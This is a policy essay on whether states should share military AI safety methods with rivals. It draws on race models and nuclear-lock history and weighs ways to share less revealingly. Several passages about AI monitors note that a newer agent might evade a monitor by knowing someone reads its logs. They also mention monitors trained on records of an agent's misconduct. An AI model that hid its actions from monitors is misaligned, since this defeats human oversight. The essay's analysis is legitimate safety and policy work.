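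Yoder and Haynes tested the model in a laboratory. Gestures of intermediate importance worked best, as predicted, but people cooperated much less often than predicted. Low initial trust also made reassurance substantially harder, although in theory it should only have required smaller first steps. Diplomats may behave differently from laboratory subjects because they have more experience and advice, but also more to lose.

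The safety offers best able to reduce enmity tend to be those that reveal the most about capability. Sending a blank incident-reporting form does A no harm, so a hostile A would send it too, and B learns nothing about A's intentions. Sharing error rates from A's target-recognition system would do A a great deal of harm, and B might reasonably conclude that an enemy would never share them. But that harm would come largely from exposing A's capability.

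### Evidence of care

Sheehan argues that leaders assume the worst about a rival's testing when they know nothing about it. The argument avoids part of this difficulty because it doesn't depend on goodwill. Sheehan wants each side to gain confidence that the other understands AI risks, without having to trust its intentions.

In the race model, a laggard (B) is harder to restrain if it assumes that the leader (A) is unsafe. Accepting defeat is worth s(1 − e) to B, where s is A's safety and e is enmity. With an enmity of 0.5, B expects only 0.1 from defeat if it thinks A's safety is 0.2, but 0.45 if it thinks it is 0.9. Evidence that A is careful therefore gives B a reason to let A win, even if enmity stays the same. A good assurance method provides some of that evidence, since A must have thought seriously about a danger to build a working test for it. But it doesn't prove that A delays deployment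 when a system fails the test.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh found that two reasonable firms will race until disaster strikes if each has too little confidence that the other is reasonable. If that confidence is high, the chance that they race forever becomes very small. If an offer showed B's leaders that A was willing to slow down, that reassurance could therefore do more good than the method itself.

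### When the rival suspects a trick

B may read the same offer as an attempt to slow it down, because extra tests take time and a leader has an interest in persuading its pursuer to run them. Even a sincere request for caution can benefit whoever makes it. According to *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a University of Chicago article on the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms may support industry-wide rules because those rules relieve the pressure to cut safety to keep up with rivals.

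B can run the method on an old system and measure how much speed or performance the system loses. If the loss is small, B has less reason to suspect that A wants to slow B down. B will have more trouble ruling out that A has left out the most useful test or hidden a kill switch in the software.

A deeper suspicion is that A is cooperating now to exploit B later. Yoder and Haynes describe this as a central argument of offensive realists, who think that states can almost never be confident of each other's intentions. A hostile state would also behave well while the stakes were low, so good behaviour is weak evidence of good intentions. Kydd's answer is to choose a gesture that a hostile state would refuse to make. B still has to recognise that A gave something up, and it may not know what A loses by sharing a secret method.

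A could make its motives easier to believe by slowing its own development. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that credibly commits to safer, slower development leads its competitors to slow down too. A free test is less persuasive when it comes from a state that is rushing its own agents into service.

### The conditions that decide it

The cut in the cost of safety needed to outweigh full revelation of capability depends on the race. The next table gives this break-even point for two teams that start with private information and receive the method together.

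| µ | Enmity | Risk before the offer | Cut in cost needed to offset full revelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.3% | 87% |
| 2 | 1 | 33.3% | 24% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 18.8% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 12.0% | None |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 77.8% | None |

The signal outweighs cheaper safety when capability matters far more than skipping precautions, as in the first row. Private races of that kind are already quite safe, so the method can remove little risk, while revealing capability adds some. In the last two rows, revealing capability makes the race safer even if the method is useless. With µ at 2, this happens whenever enmity is below about 0.29.

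Cheaper safety most reliably helps when the rival already uses the dangerous system, will deploy it whether or not it wins, and is too far behind for the method to make it a serious threat. If the rival is close behind, moderately hostile and undecided about deployment, the method may do harm even if it reveals nothing. Reassurance can make the offer beneficial overall when the rival begins with some trust and can see that the offer required a sacrifice. Otherwise, suspicion may outweigh the reassurance.

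The United States and China meet some of these conditions but not others. Both armies are likely to deploy AI whoever leads, which favours sharing. But the gap between them is probably small enough for the trailing country to contest the lead, and their enmity is well above zero, so an offer that reveals capability would be dangerous. Making safety slightly cheaper would be a poor reason to reveal much about capability, but halving its cost might justify it.

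A state can also ask for restraint in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which a leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The bargain can last because shared knowledge keeps the laggard strong enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing. When the rewards of winning are high, the bargain works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large.

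## What happened when the United States shared nuclear weapon safeguards?

The closest precedent for giving a rival AI safety methods is American sharing of nuclear weapon safeguards. The United States told the Soviet Union about coded locks in the 1960s and discussed more advanced safeguards with Russia after the Cold War, but it refused to give its locks to China or Pakistan. American officials mostly feared that sharing would show others how American weapons worked and how to bypass their protections. They had little reason to fear revealing who was ahead, because everyone already knew that the United States had advanced nuclear weapons. The history is therefore better evidence about what sharing a safeguard reveals than about whether an offer can intensify a race.

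*Keep your enemies safer* (Jeffrey Ding, 2024) asked why the United States shared some nuclear safeguards and withheld others. (Jeffrey Ding is a political scientist, not the economist Haotian Ding who modelled safety warnings.) An accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion anywhere would threaten every country, so a state with good safeguards seems to have a strong reason to share them. Earlier explanations for withholding them focused on political drawbacks and the risk of helping others build more weapons. Jeffrey Ding argued that the safeguard's complexity matters too. A simple safeguard can be shared as an idea, but a complex one depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain through practice and can't fully write down. Experts from the two countries have to trust each other and then spend a long time together to pass it on.

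The study compares four cases, using archives and 20 interviews. In each case, the United States considered sharing safeguards with a country that already had nuclear weapons. The cases differ in how complex the safeguards were, how well the experts knew each other and what the United States decided. Interviews are valuable because much about warhead safeguards is still secret, although people may remember their own programmes as more useful than they were.

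### Two kinds of nuclear lock

In 1962, President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links (PALs), for American nuclear weapons in Europe. Officials feared that a rogue officer or an allied army might seize a weapon.

The early versions were simple combination locks or coded switches that interrupted arming, and engineers could add one to an existing weapon without redesigning the warhead. A thief with enough time and tools might open the casing and wire around the lock or switch, or might guess the code. At one guess every five seconds, trying all 10,000 combinations of a four-digit code would take about 14 hours.

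Later PALs used longer codes and allowed only a few wrong attempts. With six digits and ten attempts, a thief has a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing the code. Engineers also built these PALs deep into the weapon, so a thief trying to reach the lock would have to take much of the weapon apart and would probably ruin it.

An American who advises a rival to put a coded lock on its weapons reveals almost nothing about American warheads. Helping the rival design one of the later permissive action links (PALs) reveals much more, because the lock and the warhead have to be designed together. The engineers would need to discuss where the firing signals run, which parts a thief would attack and what should happen if someone drills through the casing. The United States could change its codes if a rival learned them, but it couldn't quickly rewire thousands of warheads. The rival would also have to describe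 its own warhead to get useful advice.

### Basic help for the Soviet Union and Pakistan

John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, spoke about nuclear safeguards at an arms control conference in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis. American officials hoped the Soviet government would take notice. American scientists also raised the subject at the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs discussed arms control unofficially. According to Jeffrey Ding, the Americans shared only the general idea of putting locks on the weapons, which was enough because Soviet engineers could design their own.

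The Soviet government didn't have to ask for help, let Americans near its weapons or install a device it hadn't built. Its analysts could infer from the speech that the United States worried about unauthorised use of its own weapons, but they would have learned little about how powerful those weapons were. How much the hint achieved is unclear, because Soviet leaders already had strong reasons to control their own commanders and might have adopted coded locks anyway.

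Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and American officials came to fear that extremists might steal one. According to Jeffrey Ding's account of 1998 to 2003, the United States provided about $100 million in basic security assistance but no permissive action links (PALs). Guards can use a camera or a radiation detector without anyone explaining how a warhead fires, so this basic aid exposed little on either side.

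Pakistani officials were wary of anything closer to the weapons. They feared that an American lock might contain a kill switch, a hidden feature that would let the United States disable Pakistan's weapons. Testing can't easily rule this out, because an engineer could operate a lock thousands of times without finding a switch that responds to a single secret signal. The officials also worried about spying. Americans who fitted or maintained the locks could learn how many weapons Pakistan had and where it kept them, which would help an enemy planning to seize or destroy them.

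A recipient may therefore reject a safeguard even if the giver is sincere. The Soviet Union could avoid the problem by building its own lock. Pakistan could too, but it would have to do without the giver's experience, which is the main reason to ask for help with a complex safeguard.

### Why Russia got more than China

The United States and Russia signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement in December 1994. It let specialists from the two countries discuss how to prevent accidents and unauthorised use, including subjects well beyond the early permissive action links (PALs). Jeffrey Ding follows this cooperation until 2007 and considers it a successful transfer of complex safety technology. He attributes its success to the trust the scientists had already built by working together.

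*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes how such cooperation developed. From 1986 to 1997, Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. He first visited Russia's two main weapons laboratories in 1992, soon after the Soviet Union broke up. American laboratories then worked directly with their Russian counterparts to protect weapons and nuclear material from theft and neglect.

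The American and Russian scientists worked as peers. The United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, so a careless remark by an American was unlikely to solve a basic problem for a Russian designer. China had carried out only about 45 tests when it stopped in 1996, so its scientists had more to learn from such a remark.

China had asked for PAL technology more than a decade before that. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visited the Chinese test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen in 1982, and his hosts asked for help with the locks. Hecker reports that Agnew took the request to Washington, where Department of Energy officials refused it, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't allow such help. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted. The legal argument is debatable, because the treaty's ban on assistance concerns states without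 nuclear weapons, and China had tested its first bomb in 1964.

Jeffrey Ding's China case begins in 1990. Chinese requests for PALs again failed, partly because American officials feared that sharing them would teach China to "pick U.S. nuclear locks". That fear makes more sense for sharing locks built into a warhead than for sharing the general idea, which had been public since McNaughton's speech. China's specialists knew that PALs existed and wanted to know how to make good ones.

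Hecker and colleagues at Los Alamos saw a danger in refusing to share safeguards with China. In a 1994 paper for the Department of Energy, they concluded that China relied on careful handling to keep its weapons safe. Its warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, which prevents a significant nuclear blast if the conventional explosive accidentally detonates at any single point. China also seemed not to use explosives that are harder to set off by accident.

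After visiting China's main weapons laboratory that October, Hecker recommended cooperation in four areas, including weapon safety. But the State Department limited the first projects to non-proliferation and the protection of nuclear materials. Officials from six government bodies supervised the exchanges, and most of Washington was worried about Chinese spying and possible Chinese links to nuclear and missile programmes in Pakistan and North Korea. The two sides still did useful work, including a week in Beijing in June 1998 when they demonstrated a complete system for guarding and tracking nuclear material. But Los Alamos had lost its close contact with the Chinese weapons scientists.

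### The Cox report

A congressional committee led by Christopher Cox ended even this limited programme. Its 1999 report accused China of stealing the designs of America's most advanced warheads. Part of the evidence came from a Chinese source who approached the CIA in Taiwan in 1995 with details of the W-88, a warhead for submarine missiles. The joint laboratory projects can't have been the source of that leak because they only began in 1997. There had, however, been scientific visits since the 1970s.

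A panel of experts under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained classified information by espionage, but thought China had more likely used it to guide its own designs than to copy American warheads. The panel also recommended a separate review of contacts between the laboratories, noting that such contacts might help with safety and control. Hecker says that the government ignored this advice and that nobody has ever proved the most sensational accusations of Chinese spying at Los Alamos.

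The report also hurt the Chinese scientists. Hu Side, who had led China's main weapons laboratory, told Hecker that even friends and relatives of the country's nuclear pioneers seemed to believe they had relied on stolen American secrets. When the two sides tried to revive the programme in 2004, a Chinese general demanded a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". The head of the American nuclear weapons agency could get officials in Washington to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". The two governments continued to cooperate on civilian nuclear security, but the weapons laboratories never resumed the programme.

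Accepting help may therefore hurt a state later, when critics at home or abroad treat the help as proof that it couldn't have succeeded alone. Jeffrey Ding emphasizes trust between experts, but that doesn't fully explain this harm, because the experts at the two laboratories still wanted to work together.

### Trust or politics?

Hecker doesn't discuss Jeffrey Ding's theory, but his account challenges it. By 1994 American and Chinese weapons scientists had exchanged visits for years, and the leaders of both sides' laboratories wanted more. Washington then narrowed the programme, and the relationships weakened. If politics decided both how well the experts knew each other and what they could share, the weak ties between them may have resulted from the refusal rather than caused it.

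The Russian case has a similar problem. American politicians feared that a bankrupt Russian state would lose control of its weapons, so the laboratories had money and support that Hecker never got for China. American and Russian scientists came to trust each other partly because their governments let them. A cleaner test would need two rivals whose experts were close while their governments were suspicious, or the reverse. Hecker also took part and wanted the China programme to grow, so he may overestimate what it could have achieved.

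A third explanation concerns which side gains more. McDonnell (2023) examined three early Cold War attempts at nuclear cooperation in *Working with the Adversary*, a report for the American research organisation CNA. One was President Eisenhower's 1955 proposal that each superpower let the other photograph its territory from the air, which Moscow rejected within two weeks. The others were a pause in nuclear testing that collapsed in 1961 and the compromise on NATO's nuclear weapons that led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. McDonnell concluded that cooperation is more likely to last when neither side expects it to change their relative strength, leaders think decades ahead, and cheating is hard to hide.

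None of McDonnell's cases involves PALs, but the first condition fits Jeffrey Ding's cases quite well. The general idea of a lock gave the Soviet Union no military advantage over the United States, and Russia was already a peer. China had more to gain from a detailed exchange. This explanation doesn't require tacit knowledge, but it is compatible with one that does, since a weaker partner gains most from knowledge that only long contact can transfer.

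Hecker thinks China most wanted to learn how American laboratories trained people, tested computer codes and organised research, and that Chinese visitors cared less about particular weapon secrets. He says information about "what" soon goes out of date, while learning "how" can last forever. Classification officers can't black out a laboratory's way of working as they can a diagram.

### What the United States learned

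The United States also learned about China's safeguards. When Agnew's hosts asked for PALs, they revealed that China's own locks might be missing or inadequate, and later visits helped Hecker and colleagues identify other possible weaknesses in China's control of its arsenal. This knowledge could help prevent an accident, but it could also help an enemy judge how easily someone might misuse a stolen Chinese weapon.

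During his visit, Agnew picked up rock samples from the tunnels at Lop Nur and gave them to Los Alamos to analyse. Yanliang Pan explains in The Foreign Service Journal that what Americans learned about the tunnels' depth and geology later helped the United States estimate the power of China's nuclear tests more precisely. Seismologists can measure the shock from an underground explosion, but they need to know about the surrounding rock to work out how large the explosion was.

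China apparently expected its American visitors to gather intelligence. Five Americans visited Lop Nur and other weapons sites in 1990, and Hecker says the Chinese knew that only two were full-fledged weapons scientists. The other three were associated with foreign intelligence analysis. China gave them extraordinary access anyway, perhaps because it valued the contacts more than the secrets, or because it wanted the United States to respect its progress.

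The Chinese still controlled what their guests saw. While Hecker's group was visiting in October 1994, China carried out a nuclear test at Lop Nur, and he didn't know at the time. Hui Zhang, a researcher at Harvard, has since found that the test demonstrated principles for a new generation of warheads. Chinese scientists had told Hecker that they needed a few more tests to make their weapons safer. That was partly true, since a test in July 1996 demonstrated less sensitive explosives, but the same series of tests also gave China smaller, lighter warheads.

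### France and negative guidance

The United States tried to help France without describing American designs. In a practice called negative guidance, French scientists explained an idea for a nuclear warhead and Americans told them if it was wrong. France was an ally, so the United States had less to fear from its success, but American law restricted what officials could reveal about warheads. A 1971 letter, quoted in Rogers (1971), *Cable from William P. Rogers to American Embassy Paris*, ruled out exchanging Restricted Data in talks on nuclear safety. Restricted Data is the legal category that covers secret weapon designs. Nixon had also limited help with missiles to areas that would not give France "a distinct new capability", according to the Wilson Center's *National Security Decision Memorandum 103, 'Military Cooperation with France'* (1971).

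The limits soon came under pressure. The Office of the Historian's *France, 1973–1976* records that in June 1973 Nixon offered the French president, Georges Pompidou, help with France's nuclear programme at no "political price". That August, according to the Digital Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation, 'Visit of French Defense Minister Galley; Strategic Programs'* (1973), John Foster, a senior Pentagon official, told Henry Kissinger that France had the worst missile programme in the world and that the best approach was to look at French designs and suggest improvements. The French defence minister, Robert Galley, asked for negative guidance on the trigger of a warhead, and by September this was on a list of six areas for cooperation. The US defence secretary, James Schlesinger, warned that warhead assistance posed difficulties, according to Office of the Historian records.

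The political scientist Richard Ullman revealed the arrangement in Foreign Policy in 1989, using interviews with former officials. History News Network's *Documents from Nixon and Ford Administrations Show U.S. Assistance* (2011) compares the method to the game of 20 questions. It also reports that, according to papers compiled by William Burr of the National Security Archive, American help began in 1970–71, two or three years earlier than Ullman had thought. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*, the White House replied that the cooperation had always been legal and that it was a mistake to call it "covert". But Bruno Tertrais, a French nuclear specialist, suggested in WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation* that Washington may have violated the spirit of American law, and sometimes its letter.

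Negative guidance can reveal a lot. Suppose France has eight possible designs for a trigger and only one will work. If an American rejects one bad design, France still has seven to investigate. But if the French can ask each time whether the right design is in one half of those remaining, three answers are enough to find it. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one possibility from more than a million. If an American always objects to bad ideas, the French can also take silence as approval. Any confident answer suggests that an American laboratory has already studied the question.

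Officials also struggled to control the conversations. Ullman's sources had "no confidence that anyone really knew" what American scientists told French colleagues over meals, according to Burr's commentary, which Pete (2020) reposted. Long, informal contact helps experts convey the tacit knowledge behind a complex safeguard, but it also gives them more chances to say too much.

Safety talks led to other kinds of help. The Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Memorandum 299* shows that in 1975 the United States expanded its nuclear safety discussions with France to include underground testing. It wanted to make French tests safer and persuade France to stop testing bombs in the atmosphere. But states also use underground tests to develop better warheads. That August, the new French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, asked for negative guidance on submarines and on missiles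 that carry several warheads to different targets.

French and American politicians valued the programme for reasons other than safety. According to a 1974 Pentagon note, French political leaders didn't consider the existing work on safety and warhead handling particularly valuable. The Pentagon planned to slow this work, along with the missile assistance, after a dispute with France over energy policy. When the two countries resumed cooperation in 1975, Kissinger wanted to "dribble this out" to look forthcoming while keeping control and leverage. Rationing safety help to keep leverage leaves the partner's weapons less safe in the meantime.

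The United States also hoped to learn about French forces, and Tertrais says that cooperation on nuclear weapons later became much more of a two-way exchange. In *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird to President Nixon*, Laird advised the president to consider cooperation's effect on the "security and vulnerability of our own weapons systems". Laird was concerned that the United States might expose how to defeat its weapons, even though France was an ally and far behind.

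### How far the comparison with AI goes

The United States had shown its nuclear capability through tests long before anyone discussed weapon locks (PALs) with China, so offering them would hardly have changed China's estimate of that capability. An offer of AI safety methods could change a rival's estimate far more if it concerned an unreleased model.

China modernised its arsenal in the 1990s and has expanded it greatly since, but there is no sign that news about American weapon locks (PALs) caused either. It was already testing new designs during the laboratory visits and kept building after they stopped. So neither the lack of a race over PALs nor the later build-up helps predict whether a rival would respond to an offer of AI tests calmly or by racing.

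The nuclear evidence about what sharing reveals is more useful. General advice on testing AI is like an early permissive action link (PAL), a lock against unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon, which the United States could share as an idea. A monitor tuned to one military AI agent is more like a late PAL, because sharing either one would expose the system it protects.

Sharing AI safety methods is riskier than sharing nuclear safeguards in one way and less risky in another. A test for an AI agent can help the recipient train a more capable one, whereas a better lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. The lock might still make leaders more willing to send weapons to exposed bases. A leaked weakness in a warhead can remain dangerous for decades, because the warhead may stay in service that long. Developers replace AI models much faster, and a weakness in an old model matters less if its successor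 doesn't share it.

Replacing systems quickly also makes tacit knowledge harder to share. By the time experts from two rival states trust each other enough to work on a complex safeguard, the system it protects may be obsolete. They would have to maintain the relationship as the technology changed, which strengthens the case for the early contacts that RAND recommended.

The old nuclear contacts between the United States and China offer little basis for new cooperation. According to NTI (2026), an American nuclear security non-profit, competition between the two countries has derailed official cooperation in that field. Experts from both countries did meet unofficially in July 2026, at a training centre outside Beijing that the two governments had opened together ten years earlier.

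## Can sharing be arranged so that it reveals less?

American officials could tell the Soviet Union about coded locks because the general idea revealed almost nothing about American warheads. A state with AI safety methods can deliberately aim for the same result by removing revealing details from the method and sharing it in a way that makes the offer itself less informative. It needs to do both, because an unexpected offer can alarm a rival even if the method contains no numbers, and a method shared on a regular schedule can still include a list of the giver's worst failures.

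### Removing details from the method

The easiest thing to share is a principle without thresholds or results. A might advise B to test its agents over the full length of a real mission and compare each agent's reports with its sensor records, while keeping A's thresholds and scores secret. B can tell that A has thought about long missions, but it can't use the difficulty of A's test to estimate how capable A's agents are. But B then has to work out its own thresholds, which may be most of the work.

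Companies face a similar choice when they describe how they control unreleased models they use internally. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), information about general practices, such as training a model to follow written principles, usually reveals no specific weakness, but details of monitoring systems could. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested that a risk model's structure is often more useful to others than its exact numbers, which are more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere. If this is also true of safety tests, the numbers A most wants to hide will often be less useful to B than the structure of the tests.

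A can also demonstrate a method on an old model or on one whose weights anyone can download. With a public model, B can repeat every step, and the results reveal nothing about A's secret systems, though B can still judge how skilled A's testers are. The demonstration becomes less useful as newer systems diverge from the model used. For example, a monitor that catches an old agent deleting log entries might miss a newer agent that knows someone reads the log. If A uses one of its own retired models, its current models may share some of the weaknesses that the demonstration exposes.

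Some methods contain data from a particular system. For example, A may have trained a monitor on records of its own agent's misconduct. Retraining the monitor on invented records would hide what the agent did, but B could still see what kind of behaviour worried A, and the monitor would probably become worse at catching real misconduct.

Deleting passages is riskier because gaps attract attention, as they did when forum users studied METR's edited report on Anthropic. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes four levels of disclosure that separate the evidence for a safety claim from details of capability. At one level, researchers register what they are withholding and why, then release it once the risk has fallen. This is good practice among scientists, but a rival could use the register to learn what A most wants to protect.

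A could instead hide its own failures among others. Suppose A's agents have failed in ten ways. A gives B a list of 40 possible failures, 30 of which come from published research or were imagined by A's testers. If B can't tell which ten came from A's agents, each entry has a one-in-four chance of describing something that happened to A. B has to check four times as many problems, although some of the extra ones may affect its own agents.

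The last option is for A to comment on B's proposals without describing A's methods, as American scientists did with French warhead designs. B gets advice about its own system, but it must show A its plans first, and A's answers can still reveal what A knows. A can reduce this risk by capping the number of questions or by sending advisers who have never worked on its secret systems. Those advisers can't reveal details they never learned, but they will also miss problems that appear only in those systems.

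### Three versions of a drone test

Suppose A has a protocol for testing the target-recognition system of an attack drone. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes three levels at which companies could disclose safeguards to outside evaluators. At the lowest level, they list their safety mechanisms and the kinds of incident they track. At the middle level, they add performance figures, and at the highest, they add exact thresholds, training data and the weights of their filters. A could divide its drone protocol similarly. The savings in the table are invented and assume that B would need 12 months to develop the protocol alone.

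| Version | What B receives | What stays hidden | What B can still infer | Time B saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | Advice to test in all expected weather, to include civilian vehicles and to compare confidence with accuracy | All of A's images, numbers and results | A has thought about conditions in the field | 1 month |
| Procedure | Instructions for building image sets, scoring software and a worked example using an open model and public photographs | A's images, pass marks, ranges and results | A has probably run such tests on a real system | 6 months |
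| Full protocol | A's images, pass marks and error rates as well | The recognition software itself | How well A's drone works, where it fails and what its cameras can see | 8 months |

The full protocol saves B only two more months than the procedure because most of A's images are of little use to B. A's drone has to recognise B's tanks, so A's test set is full of pictures of them. B needs pictures of A's tanks, taken with B's own cameras. A's images would mainly show B which of its own vehicles A has photographed.

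As A shares a more detailed version of its method, the offer reveals more about A's capability, and this grows much faster than what the method saves B. Suppose B thinks there is a 20 percent chance that A has a drone that can reliably pick out targets without an operator. Suppose also that A would share each of the three versions 60 percent of the time if it had such a drone. Without one, it would share the principles 50 percent of the time, the procedure 30 percent and the full protocol 2 percent. B's belief that A has the drone then rises to 23 percent after receiving the principles, 33 percent after the procedure and 88 percent after the full protocol.

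Even after A deletes its pass marks, the test instructions in the middle version can reveal too much. If testers show a system *n* pictures of civilian lorries and it mistakes none of them for a target, they can be 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*, which is 1 percent for 300 pictures and 0.1 percent for 3,000. An instruction to use 3,000 pictures therefore reveals the standard A has in mind. A should give B the formula and let B choose the number. An instruction to test at six kilometres also suggests that A expects its drone to work at that distance. A could instead tell B to test at the greatest range at which B would allow an attack.

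Weak points are harder to handle because they are the most useful and the most dangerous part of the protocol. If white netting often fools A's drone, A can include it in a list of 20 kinds of camouflage without giving any error rates. B's testers will try all 20 on their own drone and learn which ones fool it. B's army could also drape its tanks in all 20, but it wouldn't know which of them defeats A's drone.

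Removing A's data doesn't stop any of the three versions from making B's drone a better weapon.

### Secret tests of secret systems

Special hardware and cryptography can let two parties check a result without showing each other how they got it. Nuclear scientists designed "information barriers" for inspecting warheads with a similar aim. American scientists demonstrated one to Russian colleagues at Los Alamos in 2000. It measured radiation from a closed container but displayed only yes-or-no answers to agreed questions, such as whether the container held weapons-grade plutonium.

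Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, reported the first test of one organisation's secret advanced model with another organisation's secret questions. They used a secure enclave, a protected environment on a computer chip that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The process has four main steps:

1. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, and both parties check it before they send anything.
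2. The developer sends its model and the evaluator sends its questions, both encrypted.
3. Each party reviews the other's code, with the secret parts blacked out, and approves the test.
4. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whichever parties they agreed on, and shuts down.

Google DeepMind supplied a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, an American evaluation institute, tested it with questions no model had seen before about dangers such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own secret questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

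If B loaded a military agent into such an enclave, A could test it without seeing the agent or showing B the test. They could agree that only B would receive the score. B would still learn that A had a test worth hiding. B could also work out what the test measured by comparing the scores of several versions of its agent, so A would need to limit the number of attempts. The larger drawback is that B would learn how well its agent had done, but not how to fix it or build the next test.

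The arrangement also requires trust in whoever supplies the equipment. Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave protects its users as long as the chipmaker and the cloud company don't conspire against them. Their pilot used Intel and NVIDIA chips in Google's own cloud. Google's services helped verify the software, and the evaluators couldn't inspect all the code that ran the model. AVERI accepted these conditions, but a Chinese ministry would have to trust American companies with a military agent.

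The pilot needed only one graphics chip, but the largest models would need a protected cluster. Encryption slows the calculations by less than 5 percent. Legal agreements and code review take much more effort, and two hostile governments would probably take longer to complete them than a company and a friendly institute.

Zero-knowledge proofs don't need a trusted chip. They show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a developer publishes its model's architecture, the test material, a claimed score and a cryptographic seal that ties the proof to one set of weights. An auditor can then confirm the score without learning the weights. A would therefore keep its weights secret but reveal its test and its model's architecture.

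These proofs are also far too slow for large models. *Beyond Training* (2026) says the overhead for the most advanced models is orders of magnitude too high to be commercially viable. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for models with tens of billions of parameters and treats the proofs as a medium-to-long-term alternative to enclaves.

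Both techniques protect know-how better than they hide a lead. If A proves that a secret agent completes 90 percent of its missions, B learns nothing about how the agent works but becomes certain that A is advanced. A proof that the agent always obeyed an order to stop would reveal less, but it would still confirm that the agent exists.

It is also unclear what a state would have to prove to show that its AI is safe. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors can take physical measurements, such as of the neutrons that different missiles emit, but that no equivalent measurement predicts harmful behaviour in AI. How countries can show each other that their AI systems have particular properties is likewise an open technical problem, according to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026). Even a perfect proof would cover only the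 model that A chose to test, which might not be the one it deploys.

### Making sharing routine

Suppose A has promised to send B a package of safety methods every January and always does. B then learns nothing about A's capability when a package arrives, because A would have sent it whether or not A was advanced. This no longer holds if an advanced A sometimes opts out. In the table, B initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that A is advanced, and a less advanced A always sends the package.

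| What A does when it is advanced | B's belief if the package arrives | B's belief if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Always sends the package | 30% | (never happens) |
| Opts out half the time | 18% | 100% |
| Always opts out | 0% | 100% |

In the last row, B can tell exactly where A stands, and A would have revealed less with no rule. An exemption for national security would have the same effect if only an advanced A had reason to use it. But A may follow the rule because it knows that missing a package would look suspicious.

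A less advanced giver has to be able to follow the rule too. If the package must include the records of a working multi-day agent, only an advanced giver can send it, and the recipient will know the giver is advanced. Routine sharing therefore works best for methods that either kind of giver could produce, which excludes many of the most useful ones.

It is also best to agree on sharing before either side knows who will lead. If the two sides agree in 2026 to exchange packages every January from 2028, B can't infer much about A's capability in 2030 from the arrival of that year's package. The agreement itself reveals only what A knew or expected when it signed.

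A and B could also agree on a rule that sometimes gives packages an innocent reason to be missing. Suppose a secret lottery cancels a fifth of A's packages whatever its capability, and A withholds a quarter of the rest when it is advanced. In 100 cases, 12 of the missing packages are from an advanced A and 14 from a less advanced one, so a missing package raises B's belief that A is advanced to 46 percent instead of 100 percent. The lottery deliberately creates the uncertainty that lets managers stay silent in Dye's model. However, B loses a fifth of the methods and can never check the lottery.

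### Publishing, pooling and working together

If A publishes a method for everyone, B has no reason to ask why A chose B. B will also find it harder to see the method as a trick aimed at B alone, especially after independent experts have examined it. Encryption is a good precedent. In 1997 the US government's standards institute invited cryptographers around the world to propose a new cipher, and three years later it chose a Belgian design that experts had spent years trying to break. Rivals could examine and use that cipher without learning anything about the ciphers American spies had designed for themselves.

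Publishing a safety method gives it to criminals and terrorists as well as the rival, and it can ruin a test. If the questions end up in a model's training data, the model may score well because it has seen the answers. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of such leakage in about half of 31 models. A published method can also reveal as much about capability as one shared privately if its contents or sudden appearance suggest a recent advance.

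Countries can conceal which of them contributed a method by sharing through a third party. Suppose A and four other countries send test missions to an institute, which publishes them as one collection without naming the contributors. One mission could only have come from a country with a working multi-day agent. If A had sent that mission directly to B, B would be certain that A had such an agent, but the collection doesn't show which country sent it.

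How much the pool reveals about A depends on what B already believed. Suppose B expects every country that has the agent to contribute such a mission, and the pool contains only one. B then concludes that exactly one of the five countries has the agent. If B had given each country an independent 20 percent chance of having it, its belief about A stays at 20 percent. But if B had given A a 60 percent chance and each of the others 5 percent, its belief about A rises to 88 percent. Pooling therefore does little to hide a country that everyone already suspects of leading. Learning that any country has the agent may also be enough to make B speed up.

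The institute would know who had contributed what, so it would have to resist spies and political pressure. Participants in the workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* supported giving trusted technical bodies more detail than the public. Access would depend on each recipient's security clearance and legal role. Such an arrangement is easier within one country than between rivals, whose officials don't recognise each other's clearances.

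A and B could also develop a method together from the start. A wouldn't have to hand over a finished test that revealed how advanced its models were, and B would have less reason to fear a hidden kill switch in something it had helped to write. They could try out each draft on an open model. But the work would be slow, and experts can reveal a lot in conversation. If A's engineer immediately objects that agents behave differently after thirty hours, B may suspect that A has run agents for that long.

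### What a confidential channel can achieve

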